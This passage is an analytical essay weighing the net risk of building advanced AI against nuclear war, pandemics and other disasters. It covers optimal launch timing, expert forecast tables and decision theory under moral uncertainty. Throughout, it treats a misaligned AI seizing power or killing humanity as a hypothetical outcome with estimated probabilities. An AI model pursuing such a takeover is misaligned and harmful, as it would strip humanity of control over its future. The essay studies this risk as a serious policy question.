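Suppose that background disasters happen at a rate of 0.2% a year, the launch risk starts at 20% and falls at 10% a year, and a failed launch destroys 90% of long-term value. The best time to launch is then after about 22 years if the disasters are extinctions, or about 61 years if they are recoverable catastrophes with a weight of 2%. The 17.5% in the table is the weight of a war whose survivors build a civilisation with a 50% chance of success instead of 60%.

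| Weight of a background disaster | Launch risk at the best date | Wait | Wait if a failed launch destroys only 15% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2.2% | 22 years | 4 years |
| 50% | 1.1% | 29 years | 11 years |
| 17.5% | 0.39% | 39 years | 22 years |
| 2% | 0.04% | 61 years | 43 years |

Because the launch risk falls exponentially, large differences in the weights have a fairly modest effect on the date. Making the disasters 50 times less bad adds 39 years.

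Most of the benefit of waiting also comes early. Launching immediately loses 18% of long-term value on average. If background disasters are recoverable, launching after 22 years loses about 2%, and waiting the full 61 years reduces this to 0.3%. If they are extinctions, waiting 61 years instead of 22 raises the loss from 6% to 11.5%. With these numbers, mistakenly waiting 61 years loses more than mistakenly launching after 22. Someone who thought each disaster was equally likely to be either kind should wait about 29 years.

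The formula can also use the chances from the worked example. Spread over a century, they are roughly 0.1% a year for nuclear war and 0.01% a year for extinction. Nuclear war then reduces expected long-term value by 0.002% a year and extinction by 0.01%, and the best wait is about 50 years. As in the original example, extinction provides most of the reason to hurry, even though it is less likely.

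These calculations use a rate of safety progress of 10% a year, but the real rate is hard to know. If it were 1%, the best wait would fall to 8 years when the risk during the wait is extinction, but rise to about 380 years when the risk is a recoverable catastrophe. Waiting for such slow progress is hardly worth a continuing risk of extinction, but it can be worth a continuing risk of wars that people recover from. Researchers might also make little progress for decades if they had no advanced systems to study.

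The formula leaves out the benefits of having AI earlier, such as the faster growth that Jones weighs against extinction and the longer lives that dominate Bostrom's model. If each year of delay reduced total value by a further 0.1%, the waits of 22 and 61 years would shrink to 18 and 29. But if successful AI only halved the background risk instead of ending it, each wait would be about 7 years longer.

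The formula also assumes that someone can choose the date. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Holding back every developer in the world for decades would be much harder.

### When AI changes the other risks

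Subtracting the disasters AI prevents from those it causes works only if each disaster is counted once. Sienicki and Sienicki include military escalation and biological misuse among the ways AI could lead to catastrophe. They point out that a war could come from automated systems, incomplete information and leaders under pressure to respond quickly, without an AI deciding to attack. One forecaster could reasonably call such a war an AI disaster, while another called it a nuclear one.

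In the worked example, suppose AI starts a nuclear war to seize power in 1% of futures. If the 4% chance of takeover already includes these cases, counting them again as nuclear wars adds 30 million expected deaths, which equals the AI path's entire advantage when only deaths count. Double counting matters much less for long-term value, adding only 0.02 percentage points.

AI could also raise the other risks, and overlooking this is a more serious mistake. Nuclear deterrence depends on each side being able to retaliate after an attack. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, argue that AI could weaken this ability by making missiles and submarines easier to find, or by allowing autonomous weapons to disable command systems very quickly. A country might also start a war to stop a rival from getting powerful AI first. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI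 Race* (2026) notes that AI could strengthen defences against cyberattacks as well as undermine them, but that governments lack procedures for managing this danger like those the superpowers developed over decades for nuclear weapons.

*Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) considers how AI could draw great powers into smaller wars. Sharing AI-assisted intelligence could involve them more deeply in their allies' wars, and autonomous weapons could leave less time for diplomacy. The paper concludes that these effects are somewhat likely to make war between great powers more probable. But it acknowledges that AI might help leaders manage crises, and that the superpowers avoided war during the Cold War even when the risk was high.

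These arguments do not show how much AI would change the chance of nuclear war, but even a small change would affect the worked example. The AI path causes fewer expected deaths only if AI cuts the chance of nuclear war from 10% to less than 6%. If AI instead raised it to 15%, expected deaths would be 650 million, compared with 380 million without AI. The loss of long-term value would rise only from 4.2% to 4.4%, because takeover already accounts for most of it.

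How a higher background risk affects timing depends on which AI systems cause it. If systems that already exist doubled the background risk of extinction to 0.4% a year, the best wait in the weighted model would fall from 22 years to 15. But if the extra danger came from the race towards superintelligence, slowing the race would reduce both the background risk and the launch risk, so the danger would not necessarily be a reason to finish sooner.

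Estimates for pandemics are better. Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, asked 46 experts in biosecurity and biology about the risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. The median expert put it at 0.3% for 2028, or 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists at solving laboratory problems. Most did not expect AI to do this until after 2030. But the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports that OpenAI's o3 model had already matched such a team by April 2025.

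Safeguards could make a large difference. If AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus, the median estimate was 1.25%. It fell to 0.4% if AI companies also made their models' restrictions harder to bypass and sellers of synthetic DNA had to screen customers and orders.

An AI can do well on a test without helping someone in a laboratory. In a trial by the nonprofit Active Site, 153 novices spent eight weeks on tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. Of those who could use AI, 5.2% completed all three main tasks, compared with 6.6% of those who had only the internet, and the difference was not statistically significant. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues found that forecasters who learned this lowered their median estimate of the risk of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028 from 0.3% to 0.2%. The forecasters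 said they would raise it to 0.7% if a later trial found that AI made novices five times as likely to succeed. The trial used models from mid-2025, so it is weak evidence about today's models.

Most of these epidemics would be far too small to affect the worked example directly. *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* estimates that AI could raise the yearly chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker from 0.15% to 1%, adding 12,000 expected deaths a year. Over a century that is 1.2 million, a small part of the AI path's 30 million advantage. The effect would matter much more if AI also made the worst pandemics more likely. Suppose engineered pandemics make up a tenth of the 1% chance of extinction without AI. If AI made them five times as likely, this would add 0.4 percentage points, cancelling most of the 0.5 points by which AI lowers extinction risk in the example.

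### Forecasts of different outcomes

Published forecasts are hard to compare because they often cover different outcomes. In 2022, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament asked 80 superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions, and 89 experts about the risks to humanity. It defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction as fewer than 5,000 people remaining. The Forecasting Research Institute and Rose Hadshar report these median forecasts for 2100.

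| Risk and forecasters | Catastrophe | Extinction | Extinction as a share of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons, superforecasters | 4% | 0.074% | 1.9% |
| Engineered pathogens, superforecasters | 0.8% | 0.01% | 1.3% |
| AI, superforecasters | 2.13% | 0.38% | 18% |
| AI, AI experts | 12% | 3% | 25% |
| Any cause, superforecasters | 9.05% | 1% | 11% |

The superforecasters thought a nuclear catastrophe was almost twice as likely as one caused by AI, but that AI was five times as likely as nuclear weapons to cause extinction. Which risk seems more worrying therefore depends on whether someone counts catastrophes or extinctions.

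The last column roughly shows how much of each loss weight would come from extinction alone. For nuclear weapons, the figure is close to the 2% in the worked example, but it leaves out cases where survivors never rebuild or rebuild something worse. For AI, it leaves out every takeover that more than 5,000 people survive.

Ord puts the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2120 at 10%, which is 100 times his estimate for nuclear war. Comparing his 10% with the superforecasters' 4% for nuclear catastrophe would make AI seem only two and a half times as dangerous as nuclear weapons.

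Even forecasts that use the same definition may not add up. Asked separately about extinction from any cause, the superforecasters gave a median of 1%. Subtracting their 0.38% for AI leaves 0.62% for everything else, but their forecasts for nuclear weapons, pathogens and natural disasters such as asteroids add up to less than 0.1%. Medians of different questions need not be consistent. Using 0.62% as the background risk in a net-risk calculation could therefore overstate AI's possible benefits by a factor of more than six.

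The tournament's experts were more worried than the superforecasters. *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* gives the experts' median forecasts for all causes as 20% for catastrophe and 6% for extinction. It is hard to say which group deserves more trust. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that the two groups did about equally well on 38 questions with answers by mid-2025, but this is weak evidence of how accurate their forecasts for 2100 are. Both groups also made their forecasts before the release of ChatGPT.

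A follow-up project in 2023 brought together 11 people who were very worried about AI and 11 who were sceptical. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, the worried group put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics put it at 0.12%. When the question covered the next thousand years and included large falls in population or well-being, the figures were 40% and 30%. Much of the disagreement was therefore about when serious harm would happen and what form it would take.

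That project defined an existential catastrophe as extinction or a collapse that kept either the population below a million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years. AI rule over a billion people and a booming economy would not qualify. Greenblatt guessed that only about a quarter of the existential catastrophes he expects from AI takeover would meet the definition.

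The newest forecasts come from a Forecasting Research Institute survey, conducted in May and June 2026, on AI-related catastrophes that kill more than 10% of people within five years. In the slow scenario, AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant, while in the rapid one it can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks. The table gives the median expert's forecasts.

| AI progress by 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
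|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

With rapid AI progress, the median forecast for a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 was 15%, which leaves about 5% for causes other than AI. With slow progress, the median expert attributed roughly 30% of the total risk to AI. If the risk from AI is 2%, the total is about 7%, which also leaves about 5% for other causes. This rough calculation suggests that the experts did not expect rapid AI progress to prevent many other catastrophes.

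Combining medians in this way can mislead, as the tournament's forecasts show. The survey also compared faster progress with slower progress, rather than building superintelligence with never building it. Some experts thought AI was becoming so involved in every kind of catastrophe that they could hardly imagine one without it. If they counted a nuclear war as an AI catastrophe because AI helped to start it, their forecasts might not show a fall in other risks. Still, these results don't support the idea that AI would make the world safer overall, at least when safety means avoiding mass death.

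### AI as a way out of nuclear danger

Some people argue for building advanced AI quickly because humanity will otherwise face nuclear danger until a war happens. Trade and democracy might slowly reduce the risk, but the return of authoritarian rule in some nuclear powers shows that such progress can easily reverse. On this view, conflicts between human groups are a harder alignment problem than AI, and a superintelligence with no national loyalties could help settle them.

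The argument works only if nuclear war has a very high weight. Suppose the chance of war is 1% a year, about 20 times the rate implied by the superforecasters' 4% by 2100, and each war destroys 2% of long-term value. Waiting then loses an expected 0.02% of that value a year. Launching today at a 20% risk of takeover would lose an expected 18%, about as much as waiting a thousand years at this risk of war. A ten-year delay would lose 0.2%, and ten years of safety work at the rate assumed above would reduce the expected loss from a launch from 18% to under 7%.

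Launching immediately would be justified only if background disasters destroyed at least about 2.2% of long-term value every year. A 1% yearly chance of war would fall short of that even if every war caused extinction. An immediate launch could still be justified if the launch risk were much lower, or if safety research were making almost no progress. Otherwise, permanent nuclear danger is a reason to build AI eventually, but not to hurry.

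The argument is much stronger for someone who counts deaths. A 1% yearly chance of a war that kills 3 billion people means 30 million expected deaths a year. If a takeover would kill 4 billion, and only these deaths count, the best time to launch is after roughly ten years, when the takeover risk has fallen to about 7.5%.

Another version starts from the absence of visible alien civilisations. If AI usually destroyed its creators, it would probably spread through space, and we might see it. That we see nothing could therefore mean that civilisations tend to destroy themselves with something like nuclear weapons before they can build AI. But this explanation works only if nuclear wars usually end civilisations for good, rather than leaving survivors who rebuild. There may also be no other civilisations within sight.

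### Yudkowsky's ranking of AI and nuclear war

In a March 2023 article for TIME, Yudkowsky reached almost the opposite conclusion. He called for an indefinite worldwide ban on large AI training runs, and wrote that governments should treat preventing extinction by AI as more important than preventing a full nuclear exchange. He also argued that if a country outside the agreement built a data centre for such training, its members should be willing to destroy the data centre in an airstrike.

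He later explained that he still supported the taboo against using nuclear weapons first, and meant that countries should be willing to attack with conventional weapons, even if the other side threatened nuclear retaliation. He said they should announce this clearly in advance, because uncertainty about what would provoke a military response had helped to start both world wars.

The ranking does not require concern for future generations, because Yudkowsky expects superintelligence to kill everyone, and 8 billion deaths are worse than 3 billion. The ranking would not hold for someone who expects a takeover to kill fewer people than the war and gives little weight to what happens afterwards. It also might not hold for someone who agrees with Barnett that misaligned AI could use the future about as well as humans.

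How much risk of war is acceptable to prevent an AI catastrophe depends on the ratio between the weights. The table shows the highest chance of nuclear war worth accepting to lower the chance of the AI outcome by one percentage point.

| How the outcomes are weighed | Acceptable chance of nuclear war |
|---|---|
| Deaths, if a takeover kills 4 billion and the war 3 billion | 1.3% |
| Deaths, if AI kills everyone and the war 3 billion | 2.7% |
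| Long-term value, if a takeover destroys 90% and the war 17.5% | 5.1% |
| Long-term value, if a takeover destroys 90% and the war 2% | 45% |

The last row would justify extraordinary risks, but it assumes that the survivors of a nuclear war would have almost as good a future as people have now, and that the strike lowers the risk from AI by a full percentage point. If the country rebuilt its data centre in secret, the reduction might be only a tenth of a point, and even the last row would not justify a 5% chance of war.

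Much of Yudkowsky's confidence comes from the probabilities he assigns. He thought that making superintelligence safe could easily take 30 years or more. At a background risk of 0.2% a year, a 30-year delay would reduce expected long-term value by about 6%, even if every disaster caused extinction. Waiting would be worth that loss to someone who thinks launching now would almost certainly kill everyone, but not to someone who puts the risk of a launch at 2%.

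## Choosing when the weights are disputed or cannot be compared

In the worked example, someone who counts only deaths should build AI, and someone who counts long-term value should not, even if they agree on every probability. A government still has to decide whether to build it, and so does a person who finds both ways of counting plausible.

### Attitudes to risk

The calculations so far compare options by their expected value. Pettigrew (2022), in *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, argues that people may reasonably be more cautious than expected value recommends. He imagines a birdwatcher who enjoys every new species equally. At one nature reserve she is sure to see 49 new species, and at another she has an even chance of seeing 100 or none. The risky reserve has the higher expected value, at 50 species, but choosing the safe one seems rational.

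The philosopher Lara Buchak's theory of risk-weighted expected utility allows this. It starts with the value of the worst outcome and adds each possible improvement, multiplied by a weight that depends on the chance of doing at least that well. Under expected value, the weight is that chance. A cautious person uses a smaller number, such as the chance raised to the power of 1.5. An even chance then has a weight of about 0.35, so the risky reserve is as good as a guaranteed outcome of about 35 species.

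This much caution does not change either verdict in the worked example. The loss of long-term value rises from 1.2% to 1.8% without AI and from 4.2% to 6.2% with it. If only deaths count, the AI path is still slightly better, with 514 million deaths against 556 million without AI.

But caution can change whether we should want humanity to survive. Pettigrew considers four possible futures and measures their value in years of extremely happy human life.

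| Future | Value | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Long and happy | 10¹⁹ | 1 in 100,000 |
| Long but mediocre, or happy but shorter | 10¹¹ | About 99% |
| Extinction within a century | 10⁴ | 1% |
| Long and miserable | −10¹⁹ | 1 in 10 million |

A donation to prevent extinction lowers its probability by 1 in 100,000 and makes the other three futures proportionally more likely. The donation's expected value is about a billion very happy years. But someone with the caution described above would do better to fund a charity that works towards a painless end for humanity, because that caution reduces the happy future's weight to about 1 in 32 million and raises the miserable future's to about 1 in 7 million. Pettigrew does not recommend funding such a charity. He expects many people to treat the result as a reason to reject one of the premises, and is undecided himself.

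The result depends heavily on how unlikely the happy future is. If it had a 10% chance and the miserable one were still a hundred times less likely, the same cautious person would want humanity to survive. They would prefer extinction only if the miserable future had more than about a 3% chance. Even with the original probabilities, survival would be better if art, science and other achievements made the happy future about three times as valuable. So the argument is a problem mainly for people who think a wonderful future is very improbable but want to prevent extinction because that future would be so large.

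Kowalczyk and Venkatesh (2024), in *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction*, add that hastening extinction may be a poor way to avoid a miserable future, since one could work directly against permanent totalitarianism or factory farming instead. Voluntary extinction would require everyone to stop having children, so the realistic methods are ones like war, biological weapons and reckless AI development. These could easily leave survivors in a worse world, and AI might take power without killing everyone.

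They also describe a case in which the theory has a strange implication. Two planets have a 70% chance of both becoming utopias and a 30% chance of both becoming dystopias. A cautious decision-maker would rather have both planets lifeless than accept this gamble. Humanity can die out now, or wait for technology that has an even chance of letting it prevent civilisation on the other planet too. Waiting seems clearly better for someone who dislikes the gamble, but at a somewhat higher level of caution (a power of 2), the theory ranks dying out now above waiting.

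Pettigrew also addresses people who are not cautious themselves. In his example, a climber roped to seven others must decide whether to lead them across a dangerous section, and she cannot consult them first. Five of the eight would accept the risk and three would not. He thinks she should turn back, because people who choose for others should give extra weight to the more cautious among them. Most people are fairly cautious, and future people probably will be too, so perhaps everyone should be cautious on their behalf.

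Kowalczyk and Venkatesh think a duty not to impose serious risks without consent explains the climbing case better. Nobody thinks it's wrong to give someone a raffle ticket instead of its value in cash, even though the recipient might dislike gambling. Our choices also affect which people will exist and how cautious they are. A couple might have a cautious child if they chose a risky life for it, and a bold child if they chose a safe life. Either child would then have preferred the other choice.

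*Respect for others' risk attitudes and the long-run future* (Mogensen, 2024) describes a related problem. Respecting people's attitudes to risk seems to require judging a gamble from each person's own position and then combining the results. But someone who will exist only if humanity survives has no position from which to compare survival with extinction. These replies seem strong enough to set aside the argument about other people's caution, though they do not show that being cautious oneself is irrational.

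### Tiny probabilities of enormous stakes

Maximizing expected value can also seem too risky. Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, imagine a dying person with a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a 99.9% chance of ten years, then a 99.8% chance of a hundred, and so on. Each trade multiplies the reward by ten and lowers the chance by a thousandth of its current value. After 50,000 trades, the person has less than one chance in 10²¹ of an unimaginably long life, and dies that night.

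Every trade looks like an improvement, but the final ticket is almost worthless. Beckstead and Thomas prove that every theory has to accept at least one of three unattractive claims:

- A tiny chance of a large enough reward is better than any guaranteed good. They call this recklessness.
- Sometimes no increase in a reward, however large, can make up for a slight fall in the chance of getting it. They call this timidity.
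- A can be better than B, and B better than C, without A being better than C.

Wilkinson's *In Defense of Fanaticism* (2022) defends something close to recklessness. In his example, $2,000 could buy bednets certain to save one life, or fund research with a minuscule chance of allowing infinitely many happy lives in the distant future. He finds choosing the research counterintuitive, but thinks that ruling out such choices is worse. For example, the better option could then depend on events in ancient Egypt that nobody can now affect. Barrett's *In Defence of Moderation* replies that some of these problems affect only the less plausible moderate views, and that fanatics face the rest too. Tarsney's *Small Probabilities and High Stakes* (2026) argues that rationality permits a range of attitudes between the extremes.

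One way to avoid recklessness is to ignore very small probabilities. Ignoring everything below 1 in 10,000 would not affect the worked example, where the chances of extinction and takeover are far higher. But it could exclude suffering risks completely, however bad the suffering. If a takeover has a 4% chance and one takeover in a thousand leads to vast suffering, the overall chance of that suffering is 1 in 25,000, which is below the threshold.

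This rule also depends on how one describes the outcomes. If there are a thousand ways AI could take over, each with a chance of 0.004%, the rule would ignore all of them. Beckstead and Thomas describe a better version, which almost ignores the very best and very worst outcomes, up to a fixed total probability, but no others. Dividing takeover into a thousand cases then makes no difference. This version still counts small changes in large risks in full, such as lowering the risk of extinction from 1% to 0.999%.

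Another option is to cap how good or bad an outcome can be. If the future contains 10¹⁶ lives that each count equally, lowering the risk of extinction by one in a billion is worth 10 million lives. If the future cannot matter more than 1,000 times as much as everyone alive today, the same reduction is worth about 8,000 lives. Under this cap, extinction would still be far worse than the deaths it involves. AI would also still be the worse choice in the worked example, since that conclusion only requires the future to matter an eighth as much as the present.

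A limit on badness would matter more. In the earlier example, a takeover with a 2.5% chance of leading to vast suffering was worse than extinction only if that suffering was almost four times as bad as a good future is good. If the worst possible future is only as bad as the best is good, takeover is always better than extinction there. But Beckstead and Thomas, like MacAskill and Assadi, find such a limit especially hard to believe. Someone who accepts a limit for happiness but not for suffering would give suffering risks more weight relative to extinction as the possible future gets larger.

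An upper limit on value can also make the badness of human extinction depend on remote events. If galaxies we can never reach are already full of happy civilisations, the universe might be close to its maximum value, and human extinction would make it hardly any worse. That is hard to believe, since humanity would lose just as much whether or not those civilisations existed.

### Acting on several moral views at once

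Many people are unsure which moral view is right, so the table gives the losses from each outcome on three views, with improvements shown as negative numbers. The present-people view counts only deaths, and the totalist view uses the long-term losses from the worked example. On the suffering-focused view, suffering matters 100 times as much as happiness. Its figures come from the earlier example, where a human-run future contains 102 units of happiness and 2 of suffering, while a takeover leaves 15 of happiness and 5 of suffering. The war is assumed to have a 2% chance of ending humanity's future and no other lasting effects.

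| View | Nuclear war | AI takeover | Extinction | Change in expected loss if people build AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present people only | 37.5 | 50 | 100 | −0.38 |
| Totalist | 2 | 90 | 100 | +3 |
| Suffering-focused, valuing happiness as the totalist does | −2 | 387 | −98 | +16 |
| Suffering-focused, valuing suffering as the totalist does | −0.02 | 3.9 | −0.98 | +0.16 |

Extinction is the worst outcome on the present-people and totalist views, and the best on the suffering-focused one. The last two rows are the same view on different scales. "Suffering matters 100 times as much as happiness" could mean that suffering matters 100 times as much as totalists think, or that happiness matters a hundredth as much as they think. The view gives no reason to choose one reading over the other.

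The choice of scale matters for anyone who wants to maximise expected choiceworthiness, which means averaging each option's value across moral views, weighted by how likely each view is to be right. Suppose someone gives the present-people view a 50% chance, totalism 40% and the suffering-focused view 10%. On the scale in the third row, the average loss is 100 for takeover and 80 for extinction. On the scale in the fourth row, it is 61 for takeover and 90 for extinction. Changing the scale reverses the ranking even though the person's moral beliefs stay the same.

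The decision about AI has the same problem. Suppose someone is 80% confident in the present-people view and 20% confident in totalism.

- If extinction is equally bad on both views, as in the table, they should not build AI. Totalism prevails whenever its chance of being right is above about 11%.
- If the choice between building and not building matters equally on both views, they should build it, because the more likely view prevails.
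- If one death today is equally bad on both views and the future contains 10¹⁶ lives, they should not build it. Totalism prevails even if its chance of being right is only slightly above one in ten million.

The last scale lets an unlikely view determine the decision, though it seems natural because both views agree that killing someone is bad. Beckstead and Thomas prove a more general result. Suppose someone uses expected utility for both moral and factual uncertainty, and always follows the moral views they take seriously when those views agree. If any of those views is reckless, the person must be reckless too, however unlikely they think that view is.

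Following one's favourite theory avoids this by ignoring all the others. If the present-people view has a 50% chance, totalism 40% and the third view 10%, the person should follow the present-people view and build AI. This rule needs no common scale, but it ignores how much is at stake on the other views. It also depends on how one counts theories. If the present-people view is split into two versions with a 25% chance each, totalism becomes the favourite, although the person has not changed their mind about anything.

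Another proposal, which Bostrom developed with Ord, is to imagine a moral parliament in which each view has delegates in proportion to its chance of being right. The delegates can bargain as well as vote. Those who represent present people might agree to delay AI if the others supported more spending on vaccines and medical research, which would save lives sooner. This seems closer to how a sensible person compromises between values, and it prevents a small group of delegates from dictating the result. But the outcome depends on the voting rules and on what happens if the delegates fail to agree, and there is no neutral way to choose either.

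### When there may be no exact weight

Even on a single moral view, it may be impossible to give an outcome a precise weight. Someone might compare a nuclear war that kills 3 billion people with a bloodless takeover after which everyone lives comfortably but humans never regain control, and still be unable to call either one worse after long thought. If the two were equally bad, saving one more person in the war would make the takeover the worse outcome. But that small improvement would probably not settle the question, so they do not seem to be equally bad.

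This is called the small-improvement test. The philosopher Ruth Chang argues that such outcomes can be "on a par", meaning they are comparable even though neither is better and they are not equal. Others think one outcome is worse but we cannot tell which, or that "worse" is too vague for there to be an answer. The test cannot distinguish between these explanations. In each case, a range of weights represents the person's judgement better than a single number does.

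Probabilities can be imprecise too. In a 2020 paper, Mogensen argued that once we include all the very long-term effects, we may be unable to say whether giving to a charity that prevents malaria does more good than giving to one that grants wishes to sick children. Anthony DiGiovanni has argued for a similar conclusion about attempts to improve the distant future. On his view, people have not thought of many of the ways their actions could matter, so the expected value of a strategy is often so imprecise that no strategy is better than another from an impartial standpoint.

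This goes further than most people will accept, but it is a serious objection to precise long-term weights. The objection applies much less to estimates of how many people would die in a war this century. Someone could respond by acting only on effects they can predict, but they would then need a reason to ignore the long-term effects, which may be much larger.

In the worked example, suppose the chance of takeover is between 1% and 10%, its weight is between 10% and 99%, and the weight of nuclear war is between 0.2% and 20%. Building AI could then reduce the expected loss by as much as 1.4 percentage points or increase it by as much as 9.4. The midpoint of this range favours not building AI, but it is no more significant than any other point unless there is a reason to treat the values in the ranges as equally likely.

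So advanced AI may not have a single net risk. Someone who has chosen a moral view, a scale and exact probabilities can calculate a definite total. Anyone else will get many totals, which support a decision only if the same option comes out best on all of them. Otherwise the calculation permits either choice. The choice still isn't arbitrary, because people can consider consent, fairness and whether they could reverse a mistake.

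### Methods that need less agreement

People do not need to agree on a weight if they agree on which side of the break-even point it falls. In the worked example, Soares would give a takeover a weight of about 100%, and Christiano's best guess implies 75%. Both weights are well above the break-even point of 15%, so Soares and Christiano could reject the AI path without settling their disagreement. Barnett's argument could put the weight near zero, so his disagreement with them could change the choice. The break-even point also depends on the other inputs. If the chance of takeover were 1% instead of 4%, a takeover would have to destroy 60% of long-term value for the two paths to tie.

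Ranges can settle the choice in a similar way. If the chance of takeover is fixed at 4%, its weight is between 50% and 100%, and the war's weight is between 0.2% and 20%, building AI always increases the expected loss, by between 0.5 and 3.5 percentage points. If the chance of takeover could be as low as 1%, the change ranges from a 1-point reduction to a 3.5-point increase. More research on that probability would then be more useful than a better estimate of the war's weight. But narrow ranges are hard to justify, and a range that leaves out a reasonable view hides the disagreement.

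The most demanding test requires an option to be at least as good as the alternative on every view. Not building AI fails this test when compared with building it, because the present-people view favours building. Lowering the chance of takeover passes if it doesn't delay AI or cause other harm, since takeover is a loss in every row of the table. Delaying AI to make it safer may fail, because some people alive today would die waiting for its medical benefits.

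Preventing nuclear war also narrowly fails the test, because on the suffering-focused view in the table, a small chance that the war ends humanity's future counts slightly in the war's favour. If a war would also make an AI arms race and later suffering more likely, as Tomasik fears, preventing it could be good on all three views.

The forum post *Why are longtermists so much less focused on human extinction these days?* suggests that better protection for whistleblowers at AI companies could help expose many of the largest risks, whether of extinction or permanent totalitarianism, while work on AI-enabled biological weapons is more specific to extinction. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh point out that, for a given reduction in the chance of a miserable future, it is better to shift that probability to a happy or mediocre future than to extinction, however cautious the person choosing is. A strict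 negative utilitarian would disagree, since even a happy future contains some suffering.

That exception is a problem for the test in general. The more views people include, the fewer options will pass, and one unusual enough view can rule out almost anything. So people still have to decide which views to take seriously, and they may disagree about that as much as about the weights.
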